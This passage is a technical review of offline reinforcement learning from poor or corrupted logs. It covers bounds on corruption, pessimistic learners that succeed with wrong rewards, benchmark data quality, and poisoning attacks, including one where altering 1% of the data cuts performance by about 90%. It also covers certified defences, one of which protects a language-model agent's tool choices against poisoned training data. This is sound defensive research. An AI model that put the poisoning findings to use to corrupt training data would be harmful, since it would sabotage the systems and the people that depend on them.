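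An audit could supply the bound if someone can check records against an independent source, such as the patients themselves. If 60 randomly chosen records all prove genuine, the analyst can be 95% confident that η is below 5%. Checking only arm 1 would require fewer records. Fifty false records would make up a quarter of that arm, so eleven randomly chosen records that all prove genuine would be enough.

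### Uniform coverage

With uniform coverage, the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues needs no penalty, so it doesn't use η to set one. Even so, its error from corruption is at most proportional to η/c, where c is the coverage constant. On clean data, its error goes to zero as the dataset grows.

Suppose each arm has 500 records and the learner chooses the one with the higher average. The learner still cannot tell whether the log is clean, but an adversary who changes 100 records can lower its average reward by at most 0.2. Both arms also appear in the original log, so having some records of every action is not enough to limit the loss. The rarest action's share of the records must be well above η, and the guarantee is vacuous if η is larger than c.

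The result also assumes that the underlying regression routine does not need η, which is not true of every routine. Even under uniform coverage, Nika and colleagues' method passes η to a routine that discards suspicious comparisons. Jain and colleagues' conversion could plausibly remove the need for η, but nobody has proved a guarantee for that combination in this setting.

### A small trusted dataset

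In the two-arm example, the learner could identify the right explanation from a few records that the adversary could not have tampered with. If it had 19 trusted pulls of arm 1 and checked whether most of them gave a reward, it would be right more than 99% of the time. If the trusted records came from the behaviour policy, only a fifth of them would show arm 1, so the learner would need about 95 records to get 19 such pulls. Trusted data collection is therefore more efficient when it targets the rare actions that look best in the log.

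This calculation covers only two known possibilities. Trusted data would plausibly help in larger problems too, but a general theorem would have to specify how to combine such data with a suspect log. The closest result is in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, where a learner has a log from a possibly different environment and collects new data from the target environment. The learner computes one estimate from the new data alone and another from both datasets, then uses whichever is more reliable. The paper proves that a poor log does not worsen the guarantee for online learning, while a good log improves it. But the method needs a known bound on the difference between the two environments, and the proof does not cover an adversary who also corrupts the new data.

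### Knowing who supplied each record

Labelling each record with its supplier could help if the adversary controls only a few suppliers. Suppose ten clinics each contribute 20 records of arm 1 and 80 of arm 2, and arm 1's true mean is 0.25. An adversary who controls one clinic replaces all 100 of its records with successes on arm 1. The pooled average for arm 1 rises to 145/280, or about 0.52, just above arm 2's 0.5, but the median of the ten clinics' averages for arm 1 stays near 0.25.

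The labels would not help if the adversary could change ten of arm 1's zeros to ones at every clinic, because arm 1 would then average about 0.75 at all ten clinics. They also would not help if only one clinic had tried arm 1, because there would be no other clinic to compare it with. Honest clinics may differ because their patients differ, so an unusual average does not prove corruption.

Labels plausibly help against an adversary, but this is unproved here. HetPEVI's guarantee does not apply because it assumes that the differences between sources are random.

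## How cautious learners inherit the biases of their data

In the worst case, an adversary who falsifies a small share of the rewards can cause harm that no learner can avoid. On many standard benchmark datasets, however, the learner still finds a good policy even when every reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in about 16,000 training runs and attributed it to the interaction between pessimism and the data.

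### Training with the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced all the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They tested two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI; two methods popular with practitioners, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL); and Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from the returns that followed them.

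Some of the data came from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. Its hopper, walker and cheetah are simulated robots that should run forward as fast as possible. An episode ends early if the hopper or walker falls, while the cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from the training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data from a medium policy and an expert. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. These are the scores for ATAC:

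| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Copying | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
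| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopper's medium data, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true one. Copying the data does not explain this, because it scored only 53.3. On the cheetah's data, wrong rewards scored at best about the same as copying, and on the medium-expert data they did much worse.

Other methods were less robust. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards. But Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the hopper and walker data before training with wrong rewards. CQL scored 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were removed, so the missing falls are enough to explain its failure. Removing the falls could also explain most of ATAC's improvement on the hopper data from a random policy. ATAC scored 5.6 with true rewards and 22.6 with zero rewards, but it scored 18.8 with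 true rewards once the falls were removed.

The learners also had some indirect help from the true rewards, because Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings for each dataset and kind of reward and kept the one that scored best in the simulator. Someone with only a log with wrong rewards could not do this. Decision Transformer was not tuned this way, and on the hopper's medium data it still scored about 63 with every kind of reward, well above copying.

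The remaining wrong-reward tests used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 110 recorded attempts at each. For each task, a scripted policy made 10 attempts, and the same policy with added random noise made the other 100. On a peg-insertion task, copying succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with true rewards 82%, and ATAC with wrong rewards between 83% and 92%. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72% with true rewards to 35% with zero rewards, while copying reached 88%.

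### Staying within the data

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a grid world, a small maze in which a robot has to reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action before the robot has the key. The log has 500 episodes of up to 20 steps each. In 100 episodes, the robot takes the best route and stays at the key until time runs out. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops there.

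A learner that copies the most common action walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. A pessimistic learner that works backwards with lower confidence bounds gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true rewards or any of the three kinds of wrong reward.

The learner heads for the key whether the rewards are negated, zero or random, because it gives states in which the log shows no action a value below anything the recorded rewards could produce. Every lava episode ends in such a state. Suppose this value is −20. With negated rewards, touching the lava gives a reward of 1, so the lava route is worth about −19, while the key route is worth −0.92. With zero rewards, the two routes are worth −20 and 0. Random rewards add about 10 to the key route over 20 steps, and less to the lava route because it is shorter.

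The learner avoids the lava route because it leads to states that the data does not cover. The usual penalty for rarely recorded actions alone would favour that route, which is shorter and has four times as many records.

In general, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

maximise the expected return under the recorded rewards, without ever reaching a state-action pair that the log lacks.

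Nobody programs this constraint into the learner. It follows from the fact that a pessimistic method has to perform well under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards where there are data, including functions that are very low elsewhere. One such function is

recorded reward − λ × (1 if the log lacks the pair, 0 otherwise).

If λ is large, a policy can do well under this function only by staying within the data. More pessimistic settings allow a larger λ. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct and prove that several methods have it, including ATAC, PSPI and the multi-step method of Rashidinejad and colleagues. The proofs do not cover IQL or CQL.

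This differs from copying because it looks ahead. Each action on the lava route is in the log, so a learner that checks only whether the next action appears there will follow the route until the logged data end.

A policy can stay within the data without doing the task. When PSPI was trained on the hopper's medium-replay data with negated rewards, its policy stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps in every test, even though these rewards penalised every step it stayed upright. The behaviour policies had lasted 197 steps on average. The learned policy scored only 31.0, about what a hopper would earn by standing still, while the same method scored 101.4 with the true rewards.

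The same tendency can keep a learner out of danger if the log contains no dangerous states. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every record with a safety cost and ran ATAC without safety rules. ATAC stayed within the cost limit in nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so in seven. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

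### Positive data bias

The learner's policy is good if the policies that solve the constrained problem are good. Li and colleagues call this property of the log "positive data bias" and define it for a class of reward functions, right or wrong, that the log might contain. A log is 1/ε-positively biased if, for every reward function in the class, any policy that solves the constrained problem with that reward has a true suboptimality gap of at most ε. If a policy solves the problem only to within δ, its gap may be larger by an amount of order δ.

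Informally, their main theorem assumes that the log is positively biased and covers the best policy (so C* is finite), and that the learner is pessimistic enough. Then, for every reward function in the class, the learned policy's gap is at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the log grows and the pessimism increases, and the policy is unlikely to leave the data. A learner can therefore succeed either because the rewards are correct or because the data are positively biased.

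Supervision is one source of positive bias. Suppose a supervisor in the clinic from the earlier examples blocks any prescription that would lower the patient's expected return by more than 0.1. The log then contains only the antibiotic at the first visit. At the second visit, it contains only the painkiller for patients who are still ill, but both drugs for patients who are recovering. The worst policy within this log has a return of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.00, and the best has 1.08, so wrong rewards can lower the learner's return by at most 0.08.

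The hopper's medium data have what Li and colleagues call a length bias. Episodes end when the hopper falls, so longer episodes have higher returns. A policy that avoids running out of data therefore also avoids falling. The cheetah's episodes all have the same length, so its data lack this bias. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues ended each attempt when it succeeded and marked its final state as one where the robot could stay forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They point out that the original environment does not mark states this way, and its data generally have no positive bias.

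If a log contains only data from an optimal policy, the data are positively biased without limit, because a learner can stay within them only by doing what the expert did. This no longer holds if the expert occasionally makes serious mistakes. If 1% of the recorded actions were disastrous, copying the expert would still work well, but a learner trained on negated rewards might choose the disastrous actions every time.

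To estimate the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues train a method with each of the three wrong rewards, take the lowest resulting return and calculate

best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return).

With the ATAC scores above and 100 as the best possible score, this gives about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate depends on the method as well as the data, and it requires tests in the real environment. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar check, reporting the score of IQL trained with zero rewards on every task so that readers can see how much the rewards contribute.

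### When the bias works against the user

Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log may also conflict with what the user wants, in which case correct rewards would not produce the right behaviour. This would happen in the grid world if the recording stopped as soon as the robot reached the key, without marking the success, but ran for all 20 steps when the robot wandered. With the true rewards, the route to the key would be worth 0.92 − 20 = −19.08 and wandering would be worth −0.2, so the learner would wander.

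This is compatible with the theorem, because the log no longer covers what the best policy does after reaching the key, which makes C* infinite. In small state spaces, pessimism works when coverage is good, so a harmful bias can mislead a pessimistic learner despite correct rewards only when the log has too few records, or none, of something the best policy does.

A cautious learner can easily inherit bias from records of human decisions. If a hospital's doctors never offered a certain treatment to one group of patients, a pessimistic learner would keep withholding it, even if the log accurately recorded the outcomes of other treatments. Li and colleagues note that offline learning can reproduce social biases in this way, and that relabelling the data with different rewards would not easily correct them.

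### Wider coverage makes the rewards matter more

With more varied data, a learner can reach a higher return if the rewards are correct, but wrong rewards also have more influence. If the clinic's doctors prescribe the antibiotic at every visit, a learner that stays within their log gets 0.96 whatever rewards it is given. If they toss a coin at every visit, their log covers every policy. The learner can then reach 1.08 with correct rewards, but with negated rewards it picks the worst policy, the painkiller followed by the antibiotic, and gets 0.67.

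The hopper results show the same trade-off. With true rewards, ATAC scored 84.8 on the medium data and 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data. With wrong rewards, its lowest score was 91.5 on the medium data and 48.1 on medium-replay. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can do harm when good rewards are not available. The usual advice to collect data for coverage therefore depends on reliable rewards.

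Later experiments with varied data support this. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the same three wrong rewards on new Meta-World data. For eight tasks, they used the training history of online learners up to the point where the learners succeeded about half the time. IQL's average success rate was 86% with true rewards, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated ones. On the box-closing task, its success rate fell from 93.4% to below 1% with each of the wrong rewards.

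These results do not refute the earlier ones. Choi and colleagues were comparing methods that learn rewards from human preferences, so they wanted datasets on which wrong rewards lead to poor scores. They consider D4RL unsuitable because a method that learned the wrong rewards could still score well on it. They also tested only IQL, so the experiment does not show whether a more pessimistic method such as ATAC would have done better. The choice of method matters in some tasks. In a simulated emergency-braking task, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that zero rewards hurt IQL and CQL much more than they hurt BPPO.

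### Why the reward-corruption bound still holds

Li and colleagues changed all of the rewards and often did little harm. This is consistent with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, because that bound applies to the worst combination of environment and log, and the hopper's medium data happen to be favourable.

In the hard instance behind the bound, the log contains both state-action pairs that the learner must choose between, so either choice stays within the data, and only the rewards show which is better. Similarly, pulling any recorded arm in a bandit stays within the data. When all rewards are zero, the lower-confidence-bound rule chooses the arm with the most records, which amounts to copying the behaviour policy.

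In the grid world, by contrast, an adversary who could only change rewards within their normal range would achieve nothing against a sufficiently pessimistic learner. But the contamination model of Zhang and colleagues also allows false transitions. A few fake records of a robot walking from the lava to the key would make the data appear to cover the lava route, and the learner's choice would again depend on the rewards.

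An analyst who doubts the rewards in a log cannot confirm from the log alone that its bias is positive, because positive bias is defined in terms of the true rewards. The analyst also needs to know how people collected the data, for example that a supervisor stopped every episode that was becoming dangerous.

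## What experiments with poor and corrupted data measure

The lower bounds concern the worst environment and log that a theorist can construct, while experiments measure how particular learners perform on particular logs. Many of these logs come from D4RL, the benchmark collection that Li and colleagues used for their wrong-reward tests. D4RL grades its simulated-robot data by the policy that produced it. The grades differ in both return and coverage, and data with higher return does not always have broader coverage.

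### The D4RL grades

The random grade consists mostly of the moments before the hopper falls over, because an untrained policy can't keep it upright for long. The medium grade comes from a single partly trained policy and covers a narrow range of mediocre behaviour. The medium-replay grade comes from the training history of such a policy and has a lower average return but more variety.

If the expert's policy is optimal and supplies half of the medium-expert data, C* is at most 2. In the expert grade, C* is close to 1, but the log contains little besides the expert's own choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* advises against fully random behaviour policies, and also against fully deterministic ones because they pair each state with only one action.

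In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) averaged the scores of several offline methods, including behavioural cloning, CQL and IQL, on each grade. The scores use the same scale as before, where an expert gets about 100. The table also gives the hopper data's average reward per step and a "distance score", which the next part explains.

| Grade | Hopper, reward per step | Hopper, distance score | Hopper, learners | Walker, learners | Cheetah, learners |
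|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 22 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 15.3 |
| Medium-replay | 2.4 | 238 | 75.9 | 61.0 | 41.2 |
| Medium | 3.1 | 306 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 44.8 |
| Medium-expert | 3.4 | 357 | 92.8 | 103.3 | 80.0 |
| Expert | 3.6 | 391 | 99.8 | 107.0 | 80.4 |

Learners did only slightly worse on medium-expert data than on expert data. This agrees with the theory, in which mixing an expert's log with an equal amount of other data only doubles C*. On the hopper, learners did better with medium-replay data than with medium data, even though the medium-replay data had lower recorded rewards. On the other two robots they did worse with medium-replay data, so more variety does not always make up for worse behaviour.

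*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies games with very large populations of agents, found that the number of distinct state-action pairs predicted performance well. The return of the recorded episodes was a weaker predictor, except for expert and fully random data. Van Remmerden and colleagues point out that neither number measures whether the log has enough records around the states that a good policy visits. C* measures this, but calculating it requires knowing the best policy.

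### Predicting performance from the log

*Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggested looking for two promising signs in a log before training a policy on it: a few high-return episodes in an otherwise poor log, and a large amount of exploration.

Asadulaev and colleagues instead compare the recorded actions with random ones. They first train a network to estimate the Q-function of the behaviour policy. For the recorded states, they then draw random actions and calculate the cheapest way of matching these to the recorded actions, where the cost of matching a recorded action a to a random action a′ is

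Q(s, a′) − (squared distance between a and a′).

The distance score is the total, with a correction that makes it easier to compute. Calculating the score takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

To test the distance score, the researchers created logs with seven quality levels for each robot. The distance score correlated more strongly with the learners' average performance than the average reward or the average Q-value did. On the standard D4RL grades, however, it ranks each robot's logs in the same order as the average reward per step, and both measures wrongly place the hopper's medium data above its medium-replay data. The distance score better reflects the size of the differences in learners' performance. For example, learners do about equally well on the cheetah's expert and medium-expert data. The expert data have a 38%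 higher average reward but only a 5% higher distance score.

It is also unclear how much the score reflects distance from random behaviour. In the formula above, a greater distance lowers the cost, so the Q-values must be making the score rise with quality.

A score based on the value of the recorded behaviour can also miss gaps in coverage. In the clinic, the score would be higher for the log of doctors who always prescribe the antibiotic than for the log of doctors who toss a coin, although a learner can find out how to reach the best return only from the coin-tossers' log.

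### Varying noise and complexity separately

D4RL's grades differ in several properties of the data at once. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) built artificial tasks with a known best policy, which let them vary behaviour noise separately from task difficulty.

The behaviour policy blends the best action with the output of a randomly generated network. At each step, it draws the noise network's weight uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum. The best policy is also a network, and its number of layers sets the task's complexity. The score is one minus the average distance from the best action. A learner that always chooses the midpoint of the action range scores 0.75. Each log contains 50,000 steps.

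| Maximum noise | Complexity | Behaviour policy | Copying | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

On the simpler tasks, copying reproduced the noisy behaviour, while IQL used the rewards to improve on it. At complexity 50, both learners did badly even with perfect data, and maximum noise lowered their scores by only another 0.02 to 0.03. Pleiss and colleagues think this is probably because 50,000 steps are too few to learn such a complicated policy.

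Even the noisiest log here has good coverage. With a maximum weight of 1, about a tenth of the recorded actions are still no more than a tenth of the way from the best action to the noisy one. The environment's transitions also spread visits across the whole state space, so bad actions don't keep important states out of the log. IQL's success on these logs is therefore consistent with the upper bounds for small C*, but it doesn't show what happens when good actions are rare.

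### Sixteen robots with mostly suboptimal data

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) tested poor data on 16 simulated walking robots. For each robot, the "70% suboptimal" log combined 700,000 steps from early in an online learner's training with 300,000 from late in training, when the robot walked well.

When a single network controlled all the robots, IQL scored 36.6 on these logs for walking forwards, and imitation scored 30.5. For walking backwards, imitation scored 41.4 and IQL scored 38.7. On expert data, the two scored almost the same. A large share of poor data therefore does not guarantee that offline RL will beat imitation.

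The averages hide very different results for individual robots. The table gives IQL's forward-walking scores for five of them.

| Robot | Expert data, trained alone | 70% suboptimal, trained alone | 70% suboptimal, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| ANYmal B (four legs) | 49.8 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
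| Cassie (two legs) | 79.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With separate training, nine of the 16 robots scored no more than 4% below their expert-data result, while the other seven lost about 70% or more, even though every log had the same proportion of good data. If the late steps matched the best policy, C* would be about 3.3. A pessimistic learner would do well with that much coverage in a small state space with plenty of data, but as these failures illustrate, good coverage does not guarantee success when a network has to generalise over a large state space.

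Training the robots together improved some robots' policies and made others much worse. Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to conflicting updates, in which a change to the shared network improves one robot's policy but worsens another's. Conflicts became more common as the share of suboptimal data and the variety of robots increased. Robots with less conflict gained more, with a correlation of 0.815, but this analysis covers only the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points.

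Updating the policy for one group of similarly built robots at a time raised IQL's forward score from 36.6 to 51.2 and its backward score from 38.7 to 49.6. Part of this gain came from extra computation. In a separate comparison, grouping raised the forward score from 37.6 to 52.0, but ungrouped IQL reached 44.2 when it made the same number of policy updates. Grouping the robots by their number of legs did not help.

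### Noisy versions of good policies

Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks and concluded that the promising results almost always come from data logged by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They call this way of collecting data unrealistic and argue that it favours methods that exploit it, such as pessimistic ones.

The logs of Pleiss and colleagues fit this description exactly. D4RL's random grade does not, and learners do very poorly on it. The criticism also fits the theory of Xiao and colleagues, in which someone who knows nothing about an environment cannot choose a behaviour policy that guarantees good coverage. A noisy version of a near-optimal policy is available only if someone has already found such a policy.

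They also cite other researchers' objection that benchmarks don't compare learners with the noise-free version of the policy that collected the data. This comparison can change how impressive a result looks. In the simplest task of Pleiss and colleagues, IQL raised the score from 0.836 to 0.912, but removing the noise from the behaviour policy would have raised it to 1, so IQL recovered a little under half of the score lost to noise.

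A method described as "robust to low-quality data" may therefore only be able to remove noise from good behaviour, and may not be able to find a good action that rarely appears in the log. Removing noise is enough for some applications, because the records of experienced doctors or drivers may well resemble a noisy version of a good policy. The limitation matters most for new tasks that nobody yet performs well.

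Li and colleagues found that some learners do well on favourable logs even when every reward is wrong, so these logs can also make a method look robust to false rewards.

### Altering 30% of the records

Corruption tests alter part of a standard log. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, altered 30% of the medium-replay data for the hopper, walker and cheetah. One set of tests changed only the observations, the recorded descriptions of the robot's state. The other changed observations, actions and rewards, each in a separately chosen subset of the data. If each subset contained 30% of the records, about 66% of all records had at least one false entry.

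The changes were either random or adversarial. For the adversarial tests, the researchers used a previously trained agent's value estimates to choose changes intended to do as much damage as possible.

The experiments tested IQL and RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data that limits the influence of extreme values. Each was trained with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for network settings where the training error stays low even when they change slightly. The scores are averages over the three robots.

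| Method | Observations, random | All three fields, random | Observations, adversarial | All three fields, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 13.8 |
| IQL with SAM | 46.1 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 28.2 |
| RIQL | 33.5 | 34.4 | 43.2 | 33.2 |
| RIQL with SAM | 39.3 | 39.7 | 50.4 | 29.7 |

Xu and Chen's main results do not include scores on clean data. As a rough reference, the methods that Asadulaev and colleagues compared average 59 on the same three logs. Relative to that average, random corruption lowered IQL's score by about 25 points, and SAM restored about 10 of them. Adversarial corruption lowered it by about 37 points on average, and SAM restored about 14.

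SAM lowered RIQL's score in four of 12 test conditions, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. Each result comes from only three training runs, and some vary widely. IQL's largest gain, from 16 to 55 on the hopper, has a standard deviation of 28. Xu and Chen also varied the SAM setting by robot, method and kind of corruption, and someone with only a corrupted log would have no reliable way to choose it.

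RIQL scored higher on average under adversarial corruption (38.2) than under random corruption (34.0). A worst-case adversary with the same budget would do at least as much damage as random corruption, because it could copy the random changes. The adversarial scores therefore measure how the methods handle one particular attack, and a better attack could lower them.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses "corruption" in a different sense. It changes the data-collection rule of OGBench, a newer benchmark, so that uniformly random actions replace 20%, 30% or 40% of the usual ones. If the robot carried out these actions, the log is still accurate, and the test measures the effect of noisy behaviour rather than false records. On a cube task, the paper's method did best at every noise level. On a maze task, the rival method ReBRAC did better at lower noise levels but worse at 40%. The researchers chose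 tasks on which all the methods did well with clean data, so the results apply to logs that were good to begin with.

### Random and targeted changes

The milder effects of random corruption are consistent with the lower bounds, because random changes partly cancel out and few of them fall on the rarely recorded actions that an adversary would target.

The theorems predict that a few targeted changes can do disproportionate harm, and Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) measured such an effect in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Small changes to 1% of the data, aimed at reducing coverage, lowered performance by about 90%. By comparison, IQL kept more than half of the reference score after Xu and Chen altered 30% of the records at random. The two experiments used different kinds of changes, so the comparison is only rough,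 but it shows that the corrupted fraction alone is a poor guide to the damage.

The effect of corrupted rewards also depends on the environment. For linear models, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) distinguishes environments in which an attacker can control the learned policy by altering rewards from those that resist such attacks, though its analysis is not specific to offline logs. The lower bounds concern the worst case, so many environments could still be resistant.

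### Certified defences

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. A certified defence comes with a guarantee against every possible attack up to a stated size. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first framework for certifying defences against general corruption of offline reinforcement learning data.

COPA assigns each recorded episode to one of, for example, 50 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on that episode. It trains a separate policy on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing an episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Replacing an episode can change two, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

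Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue. If an adversary changes nine votes, braking still wins by 26 to 24. Adding or removing up to nine episodes, or replacing up to four, therefore cannot change the decision. An analyst can use this guarantee without seeing the clean log. If the available log differs from the clean one by no more than this, training on the clean log would have led to the same decision.

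COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward. It follows every sequence of actions the adversary could cause and finds the one with the lowest reward. This requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only the first 400 steps of the Atari game Freeway and 75 steps of Breakout.

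They also tried counting votes from several recent states, on the assumption that good actions change slowly. This strengthened the guarantees in Freeway. In Breakout and a highway-driving task, it did not strengthen them and made the policies worse. With 50 groups and the standard method DQN, using votes from four states instead of one lowered the clean score from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in the driving task.

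Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced voting between groups with differential privacy. Their method adds random noise during training, which limits how much any small set of records can affect the result. If r changes to the log can alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ℓ, apart from a small allowance δ, then

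expected return after corruption ≥ e^(−ℓ) × (expected return on clean data − bδ),

where b is the largest possible return. Ignoring δ, the policy keeps at least half of its clean return as long as ℓ is at most log 2, or about 0.69. The guarantee also covers random environments and continuous actions, and there is no exponential search to limit the episode length.

More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers performance on clean data. The table gives their results for DQN, with logs of 976 episodes for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The last column is the average number of corrupted episodes that an individual decision can withstand.

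| Game | Defence | Clean score | Corrupted episodes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Privacy noise of 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Privacy noise of 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy noise of 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy noise of 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

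The loss in clean score needed for protection differs greatly between the games. In Freeway, a loss of about 20% protects the average decision against corruption of 10% of the log. In Breakout, a loss of 30% protects it against corruption of less than 0.5%. On the cheetah task, the method IQL had a clean score of 96.5 without noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at the three noise levels.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half of the clean return in Freeway with up to 7.17% of episodes corrupted, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. In a log of 976 episodes, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one episode, so COPA's figure must come from a much larger log. COPA's guarantee also covers the reward from one fixed starting point, not the expected return. In the table, at similar clean scores, their method's individual decisions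 withstand about six times as many corrupted episodes as COPA's in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) takes the approach of splitting the data and combining the results, and applies it to language models. It certifies an agent's choice of tools when an adversary has altered up to 0.5% of the training data. Training takes little extra computation, but using the model takes substantially more.

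Certificates are consistent with the lower bounds on learning from corrupted data because they guarantee something different. The lower bounds concern how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, while a certificate bounds the effect that corruption can have on a decision or the amount by which it can reduce the return. A policy that ignores the logged data and always takes the same action could get a perfect stability certificate, however bad that action is. To rely on a certificate, an analyst also needs outside evidence that the number of false records is within the certified limit.
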